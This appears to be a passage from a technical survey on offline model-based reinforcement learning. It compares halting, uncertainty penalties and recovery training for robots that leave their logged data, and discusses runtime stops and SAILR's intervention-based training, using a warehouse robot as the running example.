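Longer rollouts let the policy practise in more states, but they also create more opportunities for model error. To study these errors, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in learned models without any penalty, chose those whose returns the models most overestimated, and checked each imagined step against the real simulator. The errors came in spikes, after which the predictions could become accurate again, so they didn't necessarily grow as a rollout moved away from the data.

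This favours a soft penalty, since halting at the first spike discards the accurate steps that follow. But it is weaker evidence that a policy can learn to recover. Lu and colleagues loaded each imagined state into the simulator before checking the next step, so accuracy after a spike shows only that the model predicts well from an imagined state. If the spike is a wrongly predicted step on the way back to the lane, the real robot never reaches the part of the route where the model is accurate.

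They also tested how well different uncertainty measures detect the spikes, scoring each measure by average precision. When the target is the largest 1 per cent of errors, a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.01. MOReL's measure of disagreement scored 0.26, so a threshold low enough to catch most of these errors would also flag many accurate predictions. Each false alarm lowers the reward at one step under a soft penalty, but ends the rollout under a halt.

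The same measure was better at finding large errors than at finding state-action pairs far from the data. It scored 0.54 for the largest tenth of errors and 0.34 for the most distant tenth of pairs, where random guessing would score 0.1. Models can be accurate, and agree with each other, in states well outside the logged data, so either kind of penalty could treat a route back through such states as known.

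When Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO separately for each dataset, they often ended up with much longer rollouts and heavier penalties than in the original settings. On medium-quality Hopper data, rollouts lasted 42 steps and the score rose from 17.3 to 69.3. The average over 12 D4RL datasets rose from 34.2 to 65.2, almost the same as the 64.4 that Kidambi and colleagues reported for MOReL. This isn't a fair comparison of soft and hard penalties, because the MOReL figure comes from a later version of the datasets whose logged behaviour was better, and the methods also differ in their planners and starting states.

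A method can use both a halt and a penalty. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's model as similar to MOPO's with an extra rule for early termination, and presents a framework that can combine the two. Fang and colleagues' method combines a halt with a penalty, but their scores cover whole runs, so we can't tell from them which safeguard gives better behaviour in U.

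### Long rollouts without a penalty

NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' method, treats high disagreement as a truncation. It applies no penalty, and its only fixed limit on rollout length is the full episode. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of its rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

Long rollouts reduce the harm from bad value estimates. After H predicted rewards, the value estimate for the remaining steps has a weight of γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.61 after 50 and 0.007 after 500. When the rollout is long enough, most of the target comes from the model's predicted rewards, which Ni and colleagues found to be less biased than the value estimates.

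They also tested adding a penalty. On the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, a small penalty left the average almost unchanged, at 80.4 instead of 80.1, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. On four maze tasks, every penalty they tried cut the average from 43.2 to 12 or less. But on medium-quality Hopper data, which cover a narrow range of behaviour, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Dropping pessimism altogether is therefore risky when the data are narrow, which is also when a disturbance is most likely to carry a system outside the data.

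These long rollouts stay mostly in known states, because they end at the first state-action pair with unusually high disagreement. If a slip takes the robot to U, the rollout includes one action there and then ends with a value estimate. In the model, steering back leads to K, which has a well-trained value, so the action is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 if the robot drives slowly afterwards. Drifting further out leads to a state where no rollout has taken an action, which is the edge-of-reach problem again. NEUBAY can therefore learn to get back to known states in one step if the model predicts that step correctly, but its rollouts provide no training for recoveries that need several steps through unknown states.

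NEUBAY's policy also has a memory, which could help when the models predict different ways back. Each rollout uses a single one of the 100 models, so the policy must infer from experience which kind of environment it is in. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms, where the logged data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. A heavily penalised learner always pulls that arm, while an unpenalised learner tries the other and then keeps whichever pays better, losing a little reward if the new arm is worse.

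The same approach would suit a robot in U if half the models predicted that a left turn leads back and the other half a right turn. Suppose the wrong turn leaves the robot in U with no reward, and the lane is worth 8. Always turning left is worth 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6 on average. Turning left and then, if that fails, right is worth 3.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.84. But NEUBAY would cut the rollout after the first turn, because the models' predictions for it differ, so the policy would get no training on the second. Letting the rollout continue would provide that training, at the risk of using false predictions. Trying a turn is also reasonable only where a mistake would do little harm, which rules it out beside a stairwell. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty.

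## Training recovery explicitly, compared with halting

A policy can learn recovery from a rollout only if the rollout enters an unfamiliar state, continues from there and returns to the data. Some methods do without the rollout. They shift a logged state slightly to create an unfamiliar one, then train the policy to return from it. Halting gives all actions in U the same score, whereas with these methods an action scores higher the closer it brings the robot to its lane. But the scores depend on the dynamics model's predictions just outside the log, where there is little data to check them against.

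### Returning from a shifted state

Zhang, Shao and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, state deviation correction (SDC), in 2022. Suppose the warehouse robot's lane ends 50 cm to the right of its centre line, and the log shows the operator steering the robot from 40 cm to 30 cm. SDC adds random noise to the logged position of 40 cm, which might move it to 55 cm, and uses the dynamics model to predict where the current policy's action would take the robot from there. If the prediction is 60 cm, SDC penalises the policy for the gap between 60 and 30, which trains it to steer further left.

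Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, write the penalty as

E[ MMD( M(· | ŝ, π(ŝ)), N(· | s) ) ]

Here s is a logged state, ŝ is the same state with Gaussian noise added, and M is the dynamics model. N is a second model, also fitted to the log, which predicts the next state from s alone and so describes where logged behaviour leads. Each model outputs a probability distribution, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two distributions are.

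The policy must also do its task. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give SDC's full objective as

maximise E[Q(s, a)] − λ × (E[MMD] − η)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, η is a tolerated distance, and λ sets how much the correction counts. SDC needs the conservative value estimates of CQL as well. When Mao and colleagues removed the CQL term, SDC's value estimates diverged early in training.

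The model only has to predict correctly what steering does at 55 cm, so the log doesn't have to contain an action from there or any recovery. But SDC plans only one step ahead. If a robot that moves 30 cm per step is three metres outside its lane, no single action can return it, and the best SDC can do is choose the action that leaves it nearest the lane, even if a shelf blocks that route.

SDC also treats all logged behaviour as equally worth returning to, which is a poor aim if the operator often drove badly. Mao and colleagues' own method, SCAS, favours logged next states with high estimated values. It replaces N with

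N*(s′ | s) = N(s′ | s) × exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that from one position the operator went back to the lane half the time and into a parking bay the other half, and that the lane is worth 8 and the bay 0. With α = 0, SCAS aims for the two equally. With α = 0.5, the lane's weight is e⁴, or about 55 times the bay's, so N* gives the lane a probability of 98 per cent. A state that never followed s in the log still has probability 0, however valuable it might be.

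In practice SCAS never has to fit N. It takes each logged pair of successive states, s and s′, and adds the penalty

exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) × ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²

This version of M predicts a single next state, so the squared distance is smallest when the prediction equals the weighted average of the logged next states. If the operator passed a pillar sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and both sides had similar values, that average would be a position inside the pillar.

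Jiang and colleagues use an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one state to another. Given the shifted state ŝ and the logged next state s′, their C-CQL method raises the estimated value of the action the inverse model predicts and lowers the value of the action the policy currently selects. They also developed out-of-sample situation recovery (OSR), which directly trains the policy to match the inverse model's action at the shifted state. In both methods, the inverse model learns from logged pairs of states and has to extrapolate when one of the two states is shifted.

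C-CQL also gives some weight to immediate reward, because Jiang and colleagues consider it too conservative for the robot to return to the data regardless of the reward available where it is. This weight can hinder recovery. In MOReL's formula, the action in U depends on immediate reward alone, which made the robot in the earlier example drift to save energy.

### Tests of perturbation training

Most published scores for these methods come from standard benchmarks, where nobody pushes the robot. The table gives average scores from a comparison by Mao and colleagues on 12 D4RL walking and running tasks and on six AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze. The training times are for one HalfCheetah dataset on a single graphics card.

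| Method | Walking and running | AntMaze | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 59.1 | 36.3 | 250 minutes |
| OSR | 50.6 | 30.9 | 300 minutes |
| SDC | 59.6 | 48.2 | 420 minutes |
| SCAS | 67.5 | 68.5 | 140 minutes |

SDC is CQL with a recovery term, so the difference between those two rows is the best evidence on recovery training. The term helped in the mazes and made almost no difference to walking and running. Jiang and colleagues report larger gains for SDC than Mao and colleagues do. On medium-quality Hopper data, Jiang and colleagues list 91.3 for SDC and 58.0 for CQL, whereas Mao and colleagues obtained 64.7 when they reran SDC and list 53.0 for CQL. On HalfCheetah data that mix medium and expert behaviour, the SDC and CQL scores are 101.3 and 62.4 in Jiang and colleagues' paper, and 76.3 and 75.6 in Mao and colleagues' paper. Mao and colleagues had to write their own version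 of SDC, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Mao and colleagues also tested TD3+BC (which maximises estimated value while staying close to the logged actions), CQL, SDC and SCAS under disturbances. They trained each method on standard D4RL data with five random seeds. During evaluation, they added Gaussian noise of magnitude 0.5 to the policy's actions, and varied the strength of the disturbance by changing how many steps of each episode had noise. They report that SCAS scored highest at every level of disturbance and that its score fell the least as the number of noisy steps grew. They plot these results as curves and do not report the drops as numbers.

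The test is closer to real deployment than a standard benchmark, but noise on an action may not move the robot to a state outside the logged data. Mao and colleagues did not measure how often it did, or how often each policy then returned to logged states. SCAS could have outperformed the other methods by recovering well or by avoiding unlogged states. The second explanation is plausible because many of the shifted states used to train SCAS are very close to logged ones. Mao and colleagues also prove that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the SCAS penalty applied at logged states is smallest for a policy that takes only logged actions, so the same term teaches both avoidance and recovery.

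A similar doubt applies to another of their results. They collected 50,000 states that each trained policy visited on HalfCheetah and compared them with the log. The CQL and TD3+BC policies often reached states outside the log with very low values, while nearly all the states that the SCAS policy visited were inside it. That could mean the SCAS policy returned quickly after leaving the logged states or that it seldom left them.

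Mao and colleagues used a maze to compare SCAS, which trains recovery explicitly, with five other methods, including MOPO. A point robot moves around an open rectangle, 3 units by 5, and has to reach a goal near the middle. They deleted every logged transition that touched one corner region, a quarter of the floor, and then started each test run inside that region. SCAS left the region faster than the other methods and scored much better. It took 22.8 steps on average to get out and scored 572, while implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values from logged actions only, took 37.7 steps and scored 335. IQL's scores also varied far more between seeds.

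This is close to the direct test of halting described earlier, since the policies start outside the data and the step count measures the return itself, but it did not include a policy trained with a halt. Recovery is also easier on an open floor, because a push to the left has the same effect everywhere.

The maze result is more surprising given how small the training noise was. Mao and colleagues scale the states in nearly all datasets to a standard deviation of 1, then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. In each dimension, almost every shifted state is therefore within 0.01 standard deviations of a logged one. Some of the maze runs started 1.5 units from the nearest remaining data. SCAS never trained at such distances, so its network must have extrapolated from the states along the edge of the data, as a halt-trained network might also do.

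On four AntMaze tasks, noise of 0.001 or 0.01 gave the best results, no noise did worse, and noise of 1 caused a large drop. There may be no single action that leads from a state shifted that far to the logged next state, in which case the policy can't avoid the penalty. The dynamics model's predictions are probably less accurate there too. SCAS also did better when Mao and colleagues trained its dynamics model for longer, until the gains levelled off.

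### Lowering values and climbing the data density

PessORL, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) present in *Dealing with the Unknown*, works through values alone. Its designers took the idea from MOReL's pessimistic MDP, but they lower the estimated value of unfamiliar states instead of ending a rollout there. The method adds this term to CQL's training loss:

ε × (average value at unfamiliar states − average value at logged states)

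Minimising this term lowers the average estimated value at unfamiliar states and raises it at logged ones. Disagreement among several dynamics models identifies the unfamiliar states, and those with high estimated values get the largest reductions. Li, Tang and colleagues prove that, if ε is small enough relative to the weight on CQL's own term, the learned value never exceeds the true one. This holds in every state when the rewards and transitions are exact, but only in logged states when they are estimated from the log. They also prove that, if ε is large enough, the learned value is lower on average at unfamiliar states than at logged ones. They expect this difference to draw the policy back to familiar states.

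That is a good reason to expect a policy to stay out of U, but a weaker reason to expect it to leave. The policy will steer back rather than drift only if its estimated value for steering is higher. The new term lowers the estimated value of whatever the policy currently does in U, but it provides no information about what the alternatives would achieve. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the log has no information about rewards in unfamiliar states, and so none about the values of actions there. In their version for continuous actions, the policy trains only on logged states. If PessORL produces recovery, it is because of how its networks generalise.

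There is some evidence that explicit training can teach a policy to recover. Li, Tang and colleagues trained policies for a point robot on about 1,000 expert runs through a maze, all with the same start and goal, and tested them from random starting points. PessORL did better than CQL and the other methods in both mazes tested, with three seeds each. We can't tell from the returns whether the robot first rejoined the expert's route or found its own way to the goal. On standard tasks, PessORL scored 76.4 on medium-quality Hopper data, compared with 63.0 for CQL. On expert HalfCheetah data it scored 71.3, below CQL's 80.2 and well below the 94.2 of a policy that copied the expert. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute such results to value estimates that are too low.

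Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, leave the task policy alone and add a second policy just for recovery. The task policy copies human demonstrations, so no reward or value is involved. The system works in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns each camera image into a point z in three-dimensional space. Its training makes a robot action a shift the point by exactly a, so that z′ = z + a.
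2. A density model estimates ρ(z), which is high where demonstrations often passed and low elsewhere.
3. The recovery policy moves in the direction in which the density rises fastest, π_R = η∇ρ(z). Because actions and shifts are the same thing in this space, the direction is already a command that the robot can carry out.
4. The robot executes a weighted average of the two policies' actions. A rescaled density between 0 and 1 gives the weight of the task policy, and the recovery policy gets the rest.

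Reichlin and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. They collected 120 demonstrations by remote control. In one variation, they trained the task policy with each action recorded one step late. In another, they placed the object where the task policy could normally succeed, then moved the gripper in a random direction at the start of the run. They also tested a second task, pushing the cylinder to a target, with 60 demonstrations.

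| Test | Completed without recovery | Completed with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25% | 55% |
| Pick and drop, training actions one step late | 0% | 50% |
| Pick and drop, gripper displaced | 10% | 70% |
| Push to the target | 20% | 25% |

After a displacement, the robot grasped the object every time with the recovery policy and 30 per cent of the time without it. This is direct evidence that a robot can learn from a fixed set of recordings how to return after a displacement. The sample was small, with 20 trials in the first test, and the policy hardly improved pushing.

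However, Reichlin and colleagues also gave the encoder another 1,741 recorded steps, in which the arm moved as evenly as possible around its workspace. The displaced gripper was therefore outside the demonstrations but probably near positions where they had recorded an action's effect. A detector fitted to all the recordings might have labelled many actions there as known.

The recovery policy also weakens far from the data, because the density flattens out there. If the density is a single bell curve, its slope is steepest one standard deviation from the centre. At three standard deviations the slope is 5.5 per cent of that maximum, and at five it is 0.003 per cent. With a fixed η, the recovery action shrinks in the same proportion, so a robot far enough out would barely move. Following the slope of the logarithm of the density would avoid this, since for a bell curve that slope grows with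 distance from the centre.

### Learning to return by trial and error

A robot that can still practise can test a way back by trying it, without relying on a model's prediction. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) jointly trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to return the robot to its usual starting states afterwards. For two simulated runners, the reset reward depends on being near the start and standing upright, so the reset policy is trained to get up as a separate task. DeepMimic likewise trains separate policies for getting up. When training episodes end at a fall, the robot gets no practice on the ground.

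The reset policy also keeps the forward policy from taking actions that would be hard to recover from. Before the robot takes an action, the software checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. With a reset reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the estimate is roughly the probability that the reset succeeds. If the reset policy repeatedly fails, a person has to reset the robot by hand.

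This early abort resembles a halt, but Eysenbach and colleagues' method triggers it when an action seems hard to undo, whether or not the action is familiar. MOReL instead halts at unfamiliar actions, including harmless ones that the robot could easily undo. In the warehouse, MOReL would keep the robot off any floor missing from the log. The early abort would let the robot onto the bare floor once the reset policy could bring it back, but would still stop it at the top of the stairs.

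In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck that can leave its workspace, the method eventually matched ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a considerably higher reward, apparently because it spent less of its training at the bottom of the cliff.

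Practice in bad states matters even when nothing dangerous can happen. In another experiment, the robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. A policy trained without resets kept the ball in the cup once the ball got there, because this gave the maximum reward, so the policy never learned to catch it from below. When a reset policy took the ball out again, the forward policy learned to catch it.

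The experiments were all in simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. An offline learner can't make such visits. It could train the reset policy in a learned model, but its estimate of the chance of a successful reset would then come from the model's predictions.

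### Why a log may not reveal the way back

Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every offline method. Let ε be the largest share of its discounted time that the best policy spends on state-action pairs missing from the log. For any γ of at least 0.95 and any ε up to (1 − γ) / log(1 / (1 − γ)), there is an environment and a way of collecting data for which every policy learned from the log alone earns less than the best policy by at least

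R / (4(1 − γ)²) × ε / log(1 / (1 − γ))

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest loss this guarantees is only about 1.2, on a scale from −100 to 100. The result is not specific to recovery, but the same lack of information can do far more damage during recovery.

Suppose the robot is ten positions from its lane. At each position, one turn, left or right, moves it one position closer, and the other sends it back to the furthest position. The log has no actions from any of these positions. Swapping left and right at any of them would not change the log, so a learner with no other information must treat all 1,024 arrangements alike. If it picks a fixed turn for each position, its choices are correct in one arrangement and leave the robot outside forever in the other 1,023. If it turns at random, the robot gets back in 2,046 steps on average. With γ = 0.99 and a value of 80 for the lane, the value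 from the furthest position is 72.4 with the correct turns and 3.4 with random turns.

SDC, SCAS and OSR can't solve this problem, because they would need a model that predicts the turns. Halting doesn't solve it either, but it isn't meant to. If a wrong turn did no lasting harm, a policy with memory would do much better than one without, because it could remember each mistake. It would need 37.5 steps on average, but it would be learning the way back during deployment rather than from the log.

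Real environments are rarely this arbitrary. Kidambi and colleagues list smoothness and physics among the assumptions that a dynamics model can build in. They also note that how far the model's accuracy extends depends on the amount of nearby data and how the model represents a state. Building in such assumptions rules out most of the 1,024 arrangements.

Smoothness means that similar states respond similarly to the same action. Suppose that, for a given steering command, moving the robot's starting position by 1 cm changes its next position by at most 1 cm, both in reality and in the model. If the model is accurate to within 2 cm at the edge of the lane, its error d centimetres further out is at most 2 + 2d centimetres. Suppose also that the command should move the robot 30 cm to the left. If the robot starts 5 cm outside the right edge, the model predicts that it will end up 25 cm inside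 the lane, with an error of at most 12 cm, so the command certainly brings it back. If it starts 50 cm outside, the prediction could be wrong by more than a metre, so we can't tell whether the command would move the robot toward the lane or away from it.

Assumptions about physics can make predictions reliable farther from the data. If the wheels respond the same way everywhere on a level floor, the 2 cm error stays at 2 cm however far out the robot is. The encoder in *Back to the Manifold* makes a similar assumption by representing an action as the same shift everywhere. This suits an arm moving freely through space but fails when the arm hits something. For the warehouse robot, a wet patch would violate the assumption that the wheels respond the same way everywhere, and the top of a staircase would violate both that assumption and smoothness.

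Learned features may help in a less explicit way. In *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023) train a policy network to reconstruct the state as well as choose an action. On a navigation task with several regions removed from the log, including the one around the goal, they report a 167 per cent improvement over a competing method. Here too, the improvement depends on the removed regions resembling the rest.

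Logged recoveries are the most dependable addition because they record what an action did and need no extrapolation. An operator could deliberately drive out of the lane and back in a few runs, which would replace guesses about U with data. In the ten-position example, one successful trip back would be enough to identify every turn.

Any of these additions would also help MOReL. If smoothness guarantees that steering works 5 cm outside the lane, a detector that uses the guarantee can label the action known, provided its definition of accuracy tolerates errors of a few centimetres. Planning with a halt then favours steering back from that strip, as long as some rollouts start in it or pass through it. Halting and recovery training still differ in states further out, where recovery training acts on model predictions whose accuracy nobody can guarantee and halting discards them.

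### What each approach buys

In the two-speed example, driving fast is worth 9.57 if the robot can always steer back from U in one step, compared with 8 for driving slowly. If steering does nothing on the bare floor, driving fast is worth 6.90. Let q be the probability that steering works. Driving fast then has an expected value of 9.57q + 6.90(1 − q), which is above 8 when q is above 0.41. If a robot that fails to return ends up in the stairwell and loses 1 at every step, q has to be above 0.73 for driving fast to be better. If the log contains no actions from U, there is no direct way to estimate q from it.

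How fast to drive is a separate choice from what to do in U. A robot that drives slowly because the prediction may be wrong can still be pushed out of its lane, and it then loses little by trying to steer back instead of drifting. In the earlier example with a push every 50 steps, the ability to return raised the slow robot's value from 6.78 to 7.86. Relying on an unverified recovery when choosing a speed is much riskier than attempting one after a push.

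| Approach | What it assumes outside the data | What it guarantees | What it costs | How far out it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt state (MOReL) | Nothing about the model, if the detector is right | A lower bound on the return, whatever the policy does after leaving | Useful routes through unknown states | No training where every action is unknown |
| SDC, OSR, SCAS | A forward or inverse model stays accurate near the log | No return to the data in the real environment | An extra model and a noise level to choose | Trains just outside the log, then extrapolates |
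| PessORL | The networks rank unfamiliar actions sensibly | A lower bound on the value of logged states, and lower average values at unfamiliar ones | Values that may be too low | Depends on extrapolation |
| *Back to the Manifold* | An action has the same effect everywhere | None | Extra recordings across the workspace | Fades as the density flattens |
| *Leave no Trace* | Nothing, since it practises in the environment | None before it has met a danger | Real trials and manual resets | As far as it has practised |

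Halting and PessORL both have a lower bound on the policy's reward in the real environment. MOReL's bound holds because it already allows for the worst outcome after the boundary. When PessORL has to estimate rewards and transitions from the log, its bound covers only runs that start from logged states, so it does not apply to a robot that is already in U. The recovery methods could produce better outcomes there than a halt, but none of them guarantees a return to the data. The evidence for them is also uneven. Reichlin and colleagues displaced a real robot and watched it return, whereas the evidence for SDC is mostly benchmark scores.

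Returning to familiar states is not always good either. Suppose the robot often jammed against a shelf while the operator was learning to drive, and stayed there for minutes at a time. The log then contains many jammed states, so the density is high near the shelf, and a recovery policy that moves toward higher density may steer the robot there. SDC would also treat the shelf as a place to return to. SCAS gives jammed states less weight if their estimated values are low, but those values won't reflect any harm that the reward leaves out. Demonstrations by a careful expert largely avoid the problem, which is one reason the density method suits them.

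Halting has less trouble with the shelf. MOReL has no preference for known states as such, and its planner avoids the jammed ones because they earn no reward. But MOReL shares the weakness about rewards, because it treats a dangerous state like any other known state if that state appears often in the log and the reward doesn't mark it as dangerous.

### Combining a halt with recovery training

The tie in U lets a designer combine both approaches by planning with the halt first, then using SDC, SCAS or a density method to choose actions in states where every action is unknown. Apart from the one reward that MOReL's written formula still counts in U, this changes neither the pessimistic return nor MOReL's lower bound on the real return. If the recovery training is wrong, the robot may do worse than it would have by drifting, but not worse than the bound allows.

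Another possibility is to let rollouts continue through a strip just outside the data and halt them further out. Steering back is then worth 7.2 and drifting into the halt is worth −9, as at the logged edge of the lane in the earlier example, so the policy learns to return. But the planner's rollouts can now include this return, which makes driving fast appear to be worth 9.57. The planner therefore switches to driving fast, and the halt no longer keeps the robot out of the strip.

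If each step in the strip carries a penalty of 5, driving fast is worth 7.42 and the policy drives slowly again. Once in the strip, the policy still steers back, because that is worth −5 + 7.2 = 2.2, while drifting is worth −5 − 9 = −14. The penalty has to be large enough that entering the strip is not worthwhile as part of a plan. But a penalty at every step can make a long recovery look worse than a quick ending, as the three-step example in the previous section showed. The halt beyond the strip therefore has to be worse than the longest recovery that the designer wants the policy to attempt.

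Mao and colleagues did not test MOReL, but they added the SCAS penalty to three other cautious methods. On nine D4RL walking and running tasks, it raised CQL's average from 75.4 to 83.9, IQL's from 76.9 to 81.1 and TD3+BC's from 75.3 to 77.0. SCAS alone averaged 85.0, and they suspect that the combinations scored lower because they were too conservative, since SCAS already discourages actions outside the log. The results suggest that recovery training can improve a pessimistic method, although these scores again come from runs without disturbances.

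The argument about the tie assumes that the designer can change the robot's actions in U without changing them in the lane. If one neural network is trained with both the halt and recovery, the same weights produce the actions in both places, so recovery training might make the robot swerve near the edge of its lane, where it had learned from the halt to drive straight. A separate recovery network avoids this interference, but the deployed robot then needs its own detector to decide when to switch networks.

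## Making the deployed system stop as well

A robot that runs its own detector during deployment can also use it to stop. Engineers could feed the live state and the policy's proposed action to the four networks from MOReL's training and compare their predictions before the robot acts. If the predictions differed by more than the threshold, the software would shut the robot down, switch to a fallback controller or call a person. The policy would no longer need to choose good actions in U, because it would not control the robot there.

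Ainsworth and colleagues describe an earlier navigation system, by Richter and Roy, that fell back to a safe policy whenever an anomaly detector flagged the input as unfamiliar.

### When a runtime stop matches training

MOReL's proof compares the pessimistic MDP with an intermediate process that follows the real environment at known pairs and halts at unknown ones. If the deployed robot really stops at unknown pairs, and does so at once, that process is the deployment. Only the value of stopping can still differ. Let S be the true value of being stopped. The pessimistic return is then too low by

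(S + R / (1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ]

apart from the start and model terms. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a policy that always triggers the stop at step 100, a stop that is really worth −20 gives an error of 80 × 0.37, or about 29. The halt term without a runtime stop was about 73. If S is exactly what training assumed, the error is zero.

A runtime stop therefore makes deployment match training if:

- the detector fires early enough for the stop to take effect before any damage
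- the system has a safe state in which it can rest
- the halt's value in training is close to the true cost of stopping.

In the two-speed example, suppose the robot stops as soon as it slips out of its lane, and a worker carries it back after n unrewarded steps. Driving fast is then worth 1 / (0.145 − 0.045 × 0.9ⁿ), which is more than the 8 for driving slowly when n is 7 or less. A policy trained with a halt worth −10 drives slowly anyway, and when n is 5 its return is 0.44 lower than if it drove fast. Setting the halt penalty too low is more serious. If the stopped robot blocks a fire door and the true penalty is larger than the one used in training, the lower bound on the return no longer holds.

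False alarms also do more harm in deployment than in training, where they only shorten a rollout. If one ordinary state-action pair in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a robot that makes 30 decisions a second will stop about every 33 seconds. The operator could raise the threshold to keep the robot working, but the robot would then continue through some states where training always halted, and the policy would again be acting without guidance there.

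### A cart, an aircraft and a drug infusion

A warehouse cart comes closest to meeting the conditions. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and takes a tenth of a second to react. It needs 1.2 metres to stop, so a detector that fires at the edge of the lane leaves enough room if the stairwell is more than 1.2 metres beyond it. The detector can block an unfamiliar action before the cart takes it, but if the cart is pushed, it has to brake from wherever it ends up.

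A cart can rest safely on a level floor, but a sudden stop could topple a tall load. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on stopping mechanisms and their governance, describes a similar hazard on escalators, where an emergency stop can injure riders. For ordinary stops, some escalators have a "glide stop" that brings them to rest within 60 inches. A cart could likewise brake gently when its networks disagree a little, and brake hard only when they disagree a lot.

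Stops that depend on people are slower. *The Law of Stop* describes how, after a rider's death on an escalator, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the emergency stop within about two minutes. That was an improvement, but still far too slow for a cart heading for a stairwell.

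An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so the system has to hand control to a pilot or to a fallback controller, which might hold the wings level. If the pilot needs ten seconds to take over at 200 metres per second, the aeroplane travels two kilometres first. The fallback controller also has to work in the state that triggered the detector. If ice has blocked an airspeed sensor that both the policy and the fallback controller rely on, switching doesn't help.

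Process plants also have to be stopped in a series of steps, and *The Law of Stop* uses them as its example of a sequenced shutdown. An aeroplane's sequence ends only when it lands. A fixed halt value describes such shutdowns poorly. A designer could instead end each training rollout with the fallback controller's expected return from that state, but estimating this return requires data on how the controller performs in unfamiliar states.

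Switching off a machine may not stop the process it controls. In a drug infusion, for example, pausing the pump may be right if a patient on a strong painkiller starts to breathe too slowly, but it may be dangerous if the drug is holding up the patient's blood pressure. If that drug's effect halves every two and a half minutes, only a sixteenth of it remains ten minutes after the pump stops. Continuing the last dose isn't reliably safe either, because that dose may have put the patient in an unfamiliar state. The detector may also be late, because it can respond to a bad reaction only after the drug is in the body. A call to a clinician and a cautious interim dose, chosen for the drug and the patient, would make more sense than a halt.

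### Training with a stop and deploying without it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes SAILR, a method in which the stop operates only during training. The learner practises in the real environment, and a backup policy takes over when the learner proposes an action that is too risky. Designers then deploy the learned policy without the backup.

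SAILR needs a list of unsafe states and a backup policy, such as braking. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated risk of taking action a in state s and leaving the rest to the backup. The risk is a discounted probability of entering an unsafe state. The backup intervenes if

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, backup) > η

where η is a small threshold. The robot itself carries on under the backup's control, but the learner's record shows a reward of −1 followed by an absorbing state with no reward. All ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1.

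The rule compares the proposed action with the backup, so it doesn't intervene where intervening wouldn't help. Suppose that near the stairwell, driving on has a risk of 0.30 and braking has a risk of 0.02. With η = 0.05, the backup takes over. On an icy ramp where driving on has a risk of 0.88 and braking 0.90, the learner keeps control and gains experience there. MOReL would halt in both places if they were unfamiliar.

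The risk of the safest available action in a state never exceeds the backup's risk, so every state has at least one action that triggers no intervention. Wagener and colleagues prove that, as a result, an optimal policy in the modified training problem never triggers one. A policy that sometimes chooses a forbidden action cannot be optimal, because switching that choice to an allowed action in the same state avoids the penalty. The switch loses nothing, since no ordinary reward is negative.

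This argument fails for MOReL, because in U every action leads to the halt. Wagener and colleagues give an example of the same failure. From the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where an intervention is certain, while the other gives no reward and avoids intervention. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of −1, the first action is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the optimal policy takes it. A larger penalty would fix this case, but no single penalty is large enough for every task, as Thomas and colleagues' calculation also implied.

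SAILR's guarantee applies to the deployed policy, with the backup gone:

loss of return ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × P + ε
risk ≤ Q̄(start, backup) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

The loss is relative to any comparison policy, and P is the discounted chance that this policy would trigger an intervention. σ allows for risk estimates that are too low, and ε is how far the learned policy's return falls below the best return in the modified training problem. With γ = 0.99, returns run from 0 to 100. If P is 0.01, the first term adds at most 2 points to the loss.

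The risk bound is much more fragile. A threshold of η = 0.001 adds 0.1 to the permitted risk. A policy that falls half a point short of the best return would normally count as an excellent result, but it adds 0.5. A learner usually can't measure ε, so the guarantee is more useful for explaining why the method works than for certifying a particular robot.

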